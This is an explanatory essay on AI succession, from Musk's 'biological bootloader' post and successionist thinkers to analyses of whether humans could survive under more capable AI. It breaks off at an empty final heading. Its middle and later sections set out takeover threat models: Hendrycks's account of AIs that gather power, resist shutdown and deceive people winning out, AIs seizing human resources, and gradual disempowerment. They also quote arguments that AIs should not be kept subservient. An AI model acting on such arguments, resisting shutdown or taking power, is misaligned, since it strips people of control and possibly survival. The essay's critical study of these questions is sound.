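# AI succession: does it mean human extinction, or can humans live on alongside AI?

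## What AI succession means and how the dispute began

AI succession is the passing of power over the future from humans to artificial intelligence, whatever happens to humans afterward. Successionism is the view that this handover would be good, or at least that people should welcome it. Books on the subject go back to the 1980s, but few people outside robotics and science fiction paid much attention until some of the people who build and finance the most capable AI systems began to talk as though they expected or wanted the handover. Critics accuse them of endorsing human extinction, which many of them deny. Many also reject the name "successionist".

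Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, renewed the dispute on 5 October 2026. He wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when someone switches a computer on and loads the operating system. Its work is then over, but the computer does not necessarily delete it, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* points out. In Musk's metaphor, humanity is the bootloader and digital superintelligence, meaning software that outdoes people at every mental task, is the operating system.

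Musk had used the image before, in August 2014, when he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the idea as an observation, without the "hope" or the "unfortunately". In his October 2026 post, he presented the outcome he had feared as a kind of success. On the same day, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his old warning, but noted that he still worried about AI safety.

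Others were less calm, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, collected several of their reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the world's richest man "is ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and that his "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to be claiming that "we are building a successor species", and asked two of Musk's sympathisers whether they thought he was right.

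Musk did not write that humans would or should disappear. He named one condition under which a bootloader could be considered successful, without saying it was the only one. A bootloader may stay on the disk indefinitely after it has finished, so the metaphor fits equally well with a world without people and a world in which people live on but no longer matter much.

Musk came closest to clarifying his position on 1 December 2026, when the interviewer on *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast, asked him whether the bootloader idea was a tragedy or a law of nature. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the interview, he answered that digital intelligence will outweigh the biological kind by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should not leave the stage because of this. He reasoned that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas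 humans are hardy, at least on Earth, and could serve as a last safety backstop. The future he likes best is that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where vastly superior AIs look after people and help them to multiply and be happy. He clearly prefers that humans survive, but the reason he gave is weaker than that preference, since a backstop is useful only until the machines prove reliable.

He has been blunter about control, telling The Economist in July 2026 that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, according to Matt Novak's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (2026). He told his biographer Walter Isaacson that emotionally he would like humans to stay in control, but he doubted that anyone could give orders to an AI a million times more intelligent. In TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, another Chinese translation, he says that people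 let chimpanzees live in the jungle without managing their daily lives, and that superintelligence may treat people in much the same way. The Isaacson conversation came out in October, after the post, but 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) dates the recording to 6 August, so Musk cannot have been replying to Marcus and the others.

Musk forecasts that AIs will take over and hopes they will leave humans alone. Marcus's charge goes further than anything Musk is on record as saying. But Musk's tone has changed since 2014, and because he builds these systems, he is more accountable for that change than a novelist would be.

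### Four questions in one word

Much of the confusion over the post comes from the word "succession", which people use for at least four different questions: who holds power, whose experience counts, whether the successors are altered humans or new beings, and whether any biological humans remain. A person can combine almost any answers to these questions. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it, even if humans then went extinct. The article describes a New York symposium, organised by the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, where guests held different views about human survival. One biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that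 AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Some guests did not call themselves successionists.

In a 2026 essay, the writer Rudolf Laine distinguished between control successionism and experiential successionism. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Laine finds a mild form of it entirely reasonable, because AIs that nobody can corrupt might make better institutions possible than human bureaucracies. Laine is troubled by a stronger form, which holds that humans should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives, and that AIs should steer by their own volition. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, in which only AIs had experiences, would still have moral worth and might be better than the present one.

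Laine drew this distinction to classify opinions, but it also applies to events. Control succession has happened when humans no longer steer the future, though they may still exist. Experiential succession has happened when AIs have replaced humans and other organic life as the beings whose experience gives the world its value. This also involves control succession, because no humans remain to steer, but control succession can happen on its own. AIs might run everything while billions of people live comfortably under them. Or AIs that feel nothing might take control and kill everyone, leaving no conscious successor in humanity's place. Hardly any successionist wants this last outcome, which is a reason to ask whether any proposed successor is conscious.

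Human extinction here means that no biological humans are left, whether something killed them or they dwindled away. The main possibilities look like this:

| Outcome | Who steers the future | What becomes of biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | AIs, if any survive the violence | They die, at the hands of AIs or in a war over AI |
| Dwindling | AIs | They die out without violence, through falling births or a loss of livelihood |
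| Powerless coexistence | AIs | They live on as a minority with little say |
| Equal coexistence | Humans and AIs together | They live on and keep a real share of power |
| Merger | Part-machine or fully digital humans, perhaps with AIs | They may vanish as a biological kind while the persons, or their descendants, continue |

Peaceful obsolescence, in which humans lose their economic and political role without violence, has no row of its own because it can lead to either dwindling or powerless coexistence. Equal coexistence is only partly succession. Merger is hard to classify. If everyone voluntarily became a digital mind (any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain), humanity would be extinct by the biological definition, but those people might say they were alive and well.

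In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguishes people who want to build wholly new beings, which would displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island", from people who want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres says the second group is large in Silicon Valley and often objects strongly to the first, but calls both pro-extinctionist. Someone could in theory want posthumans and also want ordinary humans to stay. Torres calls this the "coexistence view", but considers it wholly implausible that posthumans would keep a useless species around. That is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and it is little evidence of what their advocates want. Torres partly concedes this in the case of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who would "probably never publicly say" that the biological species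 should die out.

### Moravec, de Garis and Schmidhuber

The first writers on the subject already disagreed about what would become of people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the image of intelligent machines as the children of human minds in *Mind Children* (1988). People would benefit from the machines' labour for a time, and then the machines would seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec also described a way for people to join them. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, checking that the patient noticed no difference, until the whole mind ran on a machine and the body could be discarded.

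Eleven years later, in *Robot* (1999), Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. This could happen without anyone intending harm. But he noted that markets are not completely free. Governments could tax the robot companies to keep the human population "in high style on the fruits of robot labor", perhaps for a long while, and laws would oblige the companies to stay cooperative. Moravec did not expect this arrangement to last. Tame superintelligences might protect people "for a while", but machines and former humans who had moved out into space would develop free of such restraints, and biological humans would sooner or later disappear. This did not much alarm him, because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form"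 and thought it right for humans to bow out once they had nothing left to contribute.

In the table's terms, this is peaceful obsolescence followed by dwindling. Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing humans to aging parents and AI to their children, but the comparison is flawed. Children can't stop their parents from dying of old age, whereas a species doesn't age in that way. If humanity faded away while its AI heirs held all the wealth, those heirs could have prevented it.

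Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, expected a war instead. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide during the 21st century over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with godlike powers. Cosmists would see building them as almost a religious duty. Terrans would oppose it because nobody could guarantee that an artilect would not brush humans aside as people do mosquitoes. A third group would try to avoid the choice by turning themselves into artilects, one component at a time, but Terrans would see them as the same threat. As artilects came closer to being built, the Terrans would conclude that they had to attack before the Cosmists finished, and the Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the resulting war, fought with late-21st-century weapons, to kill billions.

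In this forecast, humans kill other humans before any artilect has done anything. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, but with a bad conscience. He did not claim to know how the artilects would treat the survivors, and he thought a Cosmist had to accept the risk of extermination.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped to invent one of the most widely used neural networks of the 2010s, has long offered a milder forecast, in which humans survive because AIs lose interest in them. Most of the solar system's energy and material lies away from the Earth, so he expects AIs that pursue their own goals to mostly go where the resources are and then spread through the galaxy. He expects them to be interested at first in life and in the civilisation they came from. But his theory of curiosity holds that agents attend to things they can still learn from, so once AIs understand humans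 thoroughly, they will turn to one another. He told The Guardian in 2017 that they would give people about as much attention as people give ants. He meant this to be reassuring, since creatures tend to compete most fiercely with their own kind. It is reassuring only if the AIs also have no use for the places where humans live.

### Page, Musk and Thiel

These books had a modest readership. The dispute became more widely known through an argument at a party in Napa Valley, which Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described in *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that he listened late at night as Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued with Musk about digital life. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so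 sure that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page at times called him a "speciesist", someone who gives a being less moral weight merely because of its species.

Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, while Vox dates it to 2015. In Isaacson's version, Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page dismisses this as sentimental nonsense. Musk told the story again in the Tablet interview. According to Huxiu's account of the interview, Musk had said that humans must still exist in the future and that machine consciousness must not be all that remains. Page then called him a speciesist, and Musk asked Page which team he was on. Musk described this as the last straw before he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

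All of this comes from Musk, his biographer and Tegmark, whose institute had received money from Musk. Tegmark was in the room, and the accounts agree on the word "speciesist", so Page very probably said it. None of them reports Page saying that humans ought to die out. In Tegmark's account, Page believed that digital minds should be free and that things would then go well, but Tegmark doesn't say for whom. Musk took Page to be indifferent to human survival, and he may have been right. But someone can object to valuing carbon-based life above silicon-based life and still expect both to exist.

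The other famous exchange has a transcript. In June 2025, Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, interviewed Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, for the podcast *Interesting Times*. Douthat remarked that Thiel would presumably prefer the human race to endure. Thiel began to answer and stopped. When Douthat told him that he was hesitating, Thiel said that he didn't know, started and stopped again, and then explained that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked more plainly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes".

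Thiel's pause became far better known than the rest of his answer. He added that he would also like humanity to "radically solve these problems", and turned to transhumanism, the movement for remaking human beings through technology. He described its ideal as transforming the natural body into an immortal one, and complained that present-day ways of altering the body change pathetically little. He said people should be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies, and that Christianity asks for still more, because it wants to transform the soul as well. He did not describe AIs replacing people in this part of the conversation. His hesitation makes most sense as uncertainty about what would count as the human race surviving, since the humans he hopes for would have immortal bodies, and Douthat had not asked about those.

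## What Sutton, Faggella, Hanson and Verdon say will become of humans

Page, Musk and Thiel made remarks that other people have had to interpret. Richard Sutton, Daniel Faggella, Robin Hanson and Guillaume Verdon have argued their views at enough length for readers to distinguish what each predicts from what each would welcome. None of the four argues that humans must die out, but their arguments are compatible with human extinction, and Sutton has said he could accept it in some circumstances.

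### Richard Sutton

Sutton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things out and learns from the rewards it gets. He set out his case for succession in September 2025, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or other organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world.
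2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable. The first step of his argument rules out a worldwide halt, since nobody can order one. The argument depends most on the fourth step, that the most intelligent end up with the power. This is also the least secure step, because the cleverest people do not usually run countries. It requires a gap in intelligence more like the one between people and other animals, which superintelligence might well create.

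Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument. Its conclusion is only about who holds power, so it describes control succession. To conclude that humans will go extinct, Sutton would need a fifth step, in which the powerful kill everyone else or take what others need to survive, and he doesn't offer one. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Succession to augmented humans would be a merger, with altered people among those who gain power.

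Sutton also thinks people should be proud of AI succession. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed beings. Humans, like other animals and plants, are replicators. They can produce new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how the intelligence works. Engineers who design a mind will understand it and be able to change it, and that mind can then design others. Sutton says people can choose whether to celebrate designed beings as their offspring or recoil from them as strangers.

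Patel doubted that kinship is much reason to trust a successor. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over events, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Late in the conversation, Sutton added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this very important. That is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because if no authority can decide how the world develops, none can protect people who don't want to take part.

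Critics mostly quote an earlier, harsher talk, "AI Succession", which Sutton gave at a Shanghai conference in 2023. Peter Park and Max Tegmark call him a collaborator with AI in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), and quote him as saying that AIs "would displace us from existence" and that it behoves people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute the first phrase to him in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), but with "could" instead of "would".

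Both lines, the most damning in Sutton's talk, come from Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec wrote "could", but Park and Tegmark's version makes this possibility sound like a forecast. Sutton agreed with Moravec. He went on to say that people should not resist succession but "embrace it and prepare for it", and asked why anyone would want greater beings "kept subservient to us".

David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about technologists he called "cheerful apocalyptics", and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names Sutton as their distinguished advocate. In a later exchange, Price asked Sutton whether he would be fine with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK for AIs to wipe them out. He did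 not say that people are holding it back, or that he expects them to. Still, his answer was about extinction, which rules out the kindest reading of his view, that he only cares who is in charge.

Sutton has stressed cooperation in his recent talks. His abstract for *The future of AI* compares the politics of AI with the politics of people, and recommends "decentralized cooperation" in both rather than central control based on fear. NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he answered questions about losing control of AI at a lecture in Singapore in June 2025. That September he told an audience in Shanghai that people and organisations who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

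Sutton has not softened his position. He was already urging collaboration and warning against keeping AI agents in an inferior position in a 2023 talk in Toronto, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* It remains unclear what humans would contribute to a partnership with AI that outdoes them at everything.

Sutton is trying to build such minds. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the company's goal as building agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. If they succeed, these AIs will learn much less from human writing than today's language models do, so the guest at the New York symposium who expected the human spirit to live on in AIs could not expect it to live on in these.

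### Daniel Faggella

Faggella is more concerned with what kind of AI takes over. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", which he defines as a mind with such great power and wisdom that you would be happy for it to take humanity's place and "determine the future path of life itself". This definition appears in the opening of a WIRED article about an earlier gathering he held, as reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

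Faggella says a successor must be conscious, so that its existence can go well or badly for it. It must also have autopoiesis, which in biology means the way a living thing produces and maintains itself. Faggella extends the term to include the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

This second trait rests on an idea Faggella calls "potentia", after Spinoza. The AI commentator David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to mean roughly "the spark of life". Faggella means something closer to all the powers that living things use to survive, from shells and wings to language and science. Evolution has been adding to these powers for billions of years, and he sees no reason to think it will stop with humans. Vox reports that at the New York symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying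 it, and asked whether another torch might carry it further.

Faggella would consider a successor unworthy if it lacked either trait. An AI without consciousness might fill the galaxy with machinery and put the flame out, while a conscious AI that could not develop might repeat one pleasant state forever. He would count either outcome as a disaster, so he is in no hurry for succession. He has called the present race to build such systems reckless and favours international coordination to restrain it. When the writer Robert Wright interviewed him for *AI After Us* (2026), they discussed succession scenarios to avoid.

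Faggella is less clear about whether humans will survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as an example of successionists who explicitly oppose "human torment and destruction" but remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. That seems fair. The notes to his interview *Joscha Bach* say his series is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future", and people could live on while those intelligences steered. But he makes fun of the hope for what he calls an "eternal hominid kingdom", and he told the New York audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is. He predicts that humans will lose the lead, and he welcomes this only if the successor is worthy.

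Shapiro, who used to believe something similar, reads Faggella as teaching that people have a moral duty to produce a superior species "and then step aside". Humans could step aside without dying, but Faggella's successor would decide the future of all life, including whether humans have a place in it. Anyone who gladly hands over that decision has to accept that the successor might decide they don't.

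The definition also leaves open who should judge whether an AI is worthy. "You" could be anyone, including employees of the company that has just built the AI. Guests at Faggella's New York symposium in September 2025 disagreed about what they wanted. They included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Vox. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

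They also disagreed with one another. The transhumanists among them hoped to keep some version of humanity going, whereas the posthumanists wanted descendants that would leave it behind. The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly, but a transhumanist could have applauded its metaphor of the flame and the torch while expecting some version of humanity to be the next torch.

### Robin Hanson

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that even if nobody ever built an advanced AI, our distant descendants would be far more powerful than we are and hold values we would find alien. He made this case in several essays in 2023, including "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" and "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", whose title echoes Moravec. Human values have changed enormously over the past few thousand years, and many of our ancestors would be appalled by ours. Hanson sees no sign that the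 change is about to stop, and thinks faster economic growth will probably speed it up.

People who fear AI mostly fear powerful beings with strange values. Hanson argues that such beings would have come anyway, and that AI only makes them arrive sooner. He attributes much of the remaining fear to an old human habit of distrusting outsiders. He thinks AIs should count as descendants too, because they come from human civilisation and inherit much from it.

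Hanson's most detailed forecast of what happens to ordinary people is in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, made by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. It thinks and works as that person would, but its owner can copy it in moments. Copies compete for every job until wages fall to about the cost of running the hardware. That is far less than a human needs to live on, so all humans retire.

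Hanson expects many humans to retire in comfort, because they start out owning most of the capital in an economy that he thinks might double every month or so. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply the economy about 4,000 times. Someone whose savings grew even 2,000 times would become rich, though their share of the total would shrink. But he says that people with no assets, insurance, charity or state support could starve. To explain why the ems would not rob humans, he compares humans to today's pensioners, whom younger people could rob but mostly don't. The ems would also rely on the same property laws among themselves, so they would have reason not to undermine them.

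In the terms of this debate, Hanson's scenario is peaceful obsolescence and powerless coexistence, under successors who are copies of humans. He presents it as a forecast, not a recommendation. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two by the calendar, since ems would run so much faster than biological brains, and he claims to know much less about what follows. So even if human pensions stay secure throughout that period, his forecast largely leaves open whether humans will survive after it.

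The argument from changing values has a more basic weakness, and Patel's remark about Nazis applies here as much as it did to Sutton. If some future humans ought to worry us, it is no comfort that AIs resemble future humans. People try to pass on decent values to their children because they know that values can change for the worse. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead from a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their families. Its author would not have relatives sterilised or killed to make room for smarter, kinder and happier strangers, but could accept an extremely gradual improvement of humanity.

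Speed matters because slow change gives each generation time to raise the next one and argue with it. Human values can also drift without anyone dying as a result. A medieval peasant might be horrified by her descendants' values, but her family would have continued. If AIs replaced humans within a few decades, many families would end with people now alive, whatever values the AIs had. Hanson can answer that AIs are descendants too, but that argument relies on how he defines "descendant" rather than on the history of changing values. He also thinks some drift is harmful. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he warned that modern culture is losing the habits that once kept societies going, and pointed to falling birth rates as a symptom.

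### Guillaume Verdon

Verdon is a physicist who founded a company that designs energy-efficient computer chips. In 2022, writing as "Beff Jezos", he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out the movement's theory, starting with the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more. England called this dissipative adaptation.

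Verdon infers from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In his view, life replicates because more living things use up more energy, and intelligence helps them find it. He says companies and states compete for resources in the same way, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence. He argues that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. He also applies the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness, and concludes that regulation does harm because it reduces variety.

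The author of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* puts the idea that physics favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life at the core of the movement. The theorem behind it is much narrower. In its simplest form, due to Gavin Crooks, it is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here W is the work put into a system, ΔF is the part of it that the system stores as free energy, and W − ΔF is the energy lost. kT is a measure of the energy of random heat at temperature T. If a process loses ten units of kT, it is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than to run exactly backwards, which is why nobody sees an egg unscramble. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, so it doesn't rank a future full of AIs against a future full of people by how much energy each would burn. England tried to compare different outcomes, but his comparison also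 depends on how easily matter can reach each of them. And if the universe simply favoured using up energy, minds would add little, since the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Hendrycks makes the same objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he says that many people who welcome an AI takeover confuse evolution with progress and goodness.

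Verdon wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that he and some others in the movement consider themselves post-humanists. He reasoned that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and that consciousness will have to move to non-biological bodies to get there. This doesn't require anyone on Earth to disappear. Vox's description of e/acc as wanting advanced AI "even at the expense of humanity" goes beyond anything in the *Notes*. In a Q&A later in 2022, e/acc's writers denied that they wanted to get rid of humans, and called human flourishing one of their core values. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical essay, complained that it relied on what Verdon's opponents think he believes. The commenter sent readers to Verdon's own manifesto, and first quoted the passage about having no particular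 allegiance to the biological substrate.

Verdon can be fond of people and still have no allegiance to biology. These attitudes conflict only if growth and human survival do, and in that case the theory in the *Notes* puts growth first. He may not expect such a conflict, but nothing in the physics rules it out. He is also relaxed about whether AI will be conscious. Faggella thinks its builders could fail to make it so, but Verdon says conscious superintelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. He gives no evidence for this, and if he is wrong, the consciousness he wants to spread to the stars could disappear before it gets there.

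The case for haste is weak even if one accepts Verdon's goal of cosmic expansion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks estimates that each year of delay would mean, at worst, losing a few galaxies that could have been colonised. Someone who wanted minds to spread through the universe and also loved humans could therefore accept a slower pace.

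## Whether humans could last alongside more capable AI

Hanson's retired humans live well only while richer and faster minds keep respecting their property. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University, explained in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) why such minds might lose almost nothing by doing so.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Shulman and Bostrom start from the view that digital minds could get far more well-being out of the same resources than humans can. Computer hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human brain and body, and a digital mind needs no house and doesn't fall ill. On fast hardware it could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, and its designers could leave out boredom and much of the pain that evolution built into animals. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month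 could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, that energy could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. Under simple utilitarianism, which counts only total well-being, it would be right to let the person die. Shulman and Bostrom say the theory also implies letting humanity perish once people were no longer useful.

They then compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For an ordinary human, they estimate, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even 0.01% of it would be a fortune. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer the split to a gamble on getting everything.

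In a simplified example, which is not a forecast, humans start with all of an economy's income, which is 100. AIs then make the economy a thousand times larger, so total income is 100,000, while the human share falls from 100% to 1%. Humans now receive 1,000, ten times as much as before, though they have lost nearly all their relative wealth and probably their power with it. Their income rises only if the economy grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. If their share fell to 0.01%, the economy would have to grow ten thousandfold just to keep their income at 100.

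The money keeps people alive only if someone enforces their property rights. Digital minds could copy themselves until they were the great majority of voters, then vote to rewrite the property laws. If a state paid everyone the same basic income, the copying would drain its budget until the payment no longer covered a human's food. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that humans might also accept if they could multiply as fast. Anyone who made a new mind might have to set aside money for its upkeep, or a mind that copied itself might have to share one vote with all its copies.

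People must also be able to afford land and energy. A tenfold rise in income would help little if AIs bid up the price of farmland a hundredfold, and Moravec expected a free market to drive people out in roughly this way. Waste heat sets a physical limit as well. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an economy a thousand times larger used a thousand times as much energy, all of it on Earth and supplied by fusion or sunlight collected in space, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C. Even if AIs respected human property rights, they could still make farmland useless this way, unless they did most of their work away from Earth, as Schmidhuber expects.

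Above all, the AIs have to keep the bargain after humans have lost the means to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the greater challenge. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect humans and will design later generations to want the same. They compare humans in that world to other minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The history of the white rhino offers little reassurance. Humans could easily have afforded to save both subspecies, but hunters had reduced the southern one to about a hundred animals or fewer before anyone protected it properly, and by 2018 only two females of the northern one remained.

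*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper it discusses seems to conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh people. Each mind might have a stronger claim than a human, or there might be very many of them. This matters for survival because a law against unlimited copying could limit their numbers, but it wouldn't help if a single mind's needs really did count for more than everyone else's.

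### Competition among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to doubt that AIs friendly to humans would stay in the majority. Natural selection works on any population, living or not, when its members differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He argues that AIs will meet all three conditions because developers will build many kinds, copy the designs that succeed and train new systems on the output of old ones, while companies and armies will adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals.

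Hendrycks then argues that competition pushes people to give up control bit by bit, because a company that keeps humans in charge of every decision will lose to one that lets its AIs act alone. AIs that gather power, resist being shut down and deceive people when it benefits them will tend to outlast the rest. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, even if they bear no malice.

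Animals also evolved to cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons they did so would protect people. Animals help their relatives, and he argues that AIs would be more like one another than like humans. Animals also return favours, but humans would have little to offer AIs that did everything better and faster.

This argument leads to his complaint that researchers who welcome succession confuse evolution with progress. Selection favors whatever spreads, and it has produced tapeworms as well as people. The AIs that won such a contest might be no wiser or happier than the humans they displaced.

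So far, the argument leads only to humans losing power. For humans to go extinct, selfish AIs would also have to want the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and take them. Hendrycks considers this a serious danger, but selection alone doesn't guarantee it.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Their objection holds for the years before succession. After that, humans no longer choose which systems to copy, so the objection holds only if the AIs they bred earlier keep choosing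 gentle successors.

There is also reason to doubt that competition would eliminate generosity, if supporting humans costs as little as Shulman and Bostrom suppose. Suppose two equally wealthy groups of AIs reinvest all their income, except that one spends 0.01% of it on people. By the time the group that spends nothing on people had grown by a factor of a billion billion, the generous group would be less than half a percent behind. The AIs could run out of resources for growth before such weak competition eliminated the generous group.

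But the calculation assumes that humans already have a tiny share. At the start they own nearly everything on a crowded planet, and AIs that seized it would gain far more than 0.01%. The transition may therefore be the most dangerous time for humans, because they will still have a lot worth taking while losing the ability to defend it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could also lose their place without any AI seizing anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without them. AI could take away that dependence in each case:

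- **The economy.** Companies need workers and then sell to the people who earn wages. If AIs do the work, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people need.
- **Culture.** Ideas have so far needed human minds to invent and spread them, which limits how harmful they can be to their hosts. AIs could produce most culture and pass it to one another, and it could then develop in directions that do people no good.
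- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore the public completely. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police would have much less to fear from a strike or an uprising.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence politics, and AI-made culture can persuade voters to accept the arrangement. This can happen without anyone intending it, because replacing a person with a better machine is a sensible choice for each employer or minister.

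In a Guardian article summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud described the early stages. Companies stop hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, and people who still have jobs spend more of their time accepting an AI's suggestions. Duvenaud thinks people can still prevent the outcome. He wants governments to track and regulate AI's influence, citizens to get better at organising themselves, and researchers to learn how a civilisation can be steered at all.

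The paper mainly concludes that humans could permanently lose their influence, which it counts as an existential catastrophe even if people live on. Humans would go extinct if they eventually could not afford food and shelter and no government helped them. Oil states are a rough precedent because their governments can fund themselves without their people's work. Equatorial Guinea's rulers became rich while much of the population stayed poor, whereas Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, saved the money for its citizens. If AI follows the same pattern, much depends on how good a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

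One objection is that people can have power by owning things, even if they don't work. Shareholders control companies they have never visited. AIs that faithfully served their owners could warn them that they were losing influence and help them stop it. This is a good reply for people with property, but billions of people own very little, and a loyal AI adviser can't give them bargaining power. The objection does make extinction less likely than lost power, because for humanity to die out this way, the process would have to ruin even the last human owners while AIs that still obeyed them did nothing to stop it.

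### Merging with the machines

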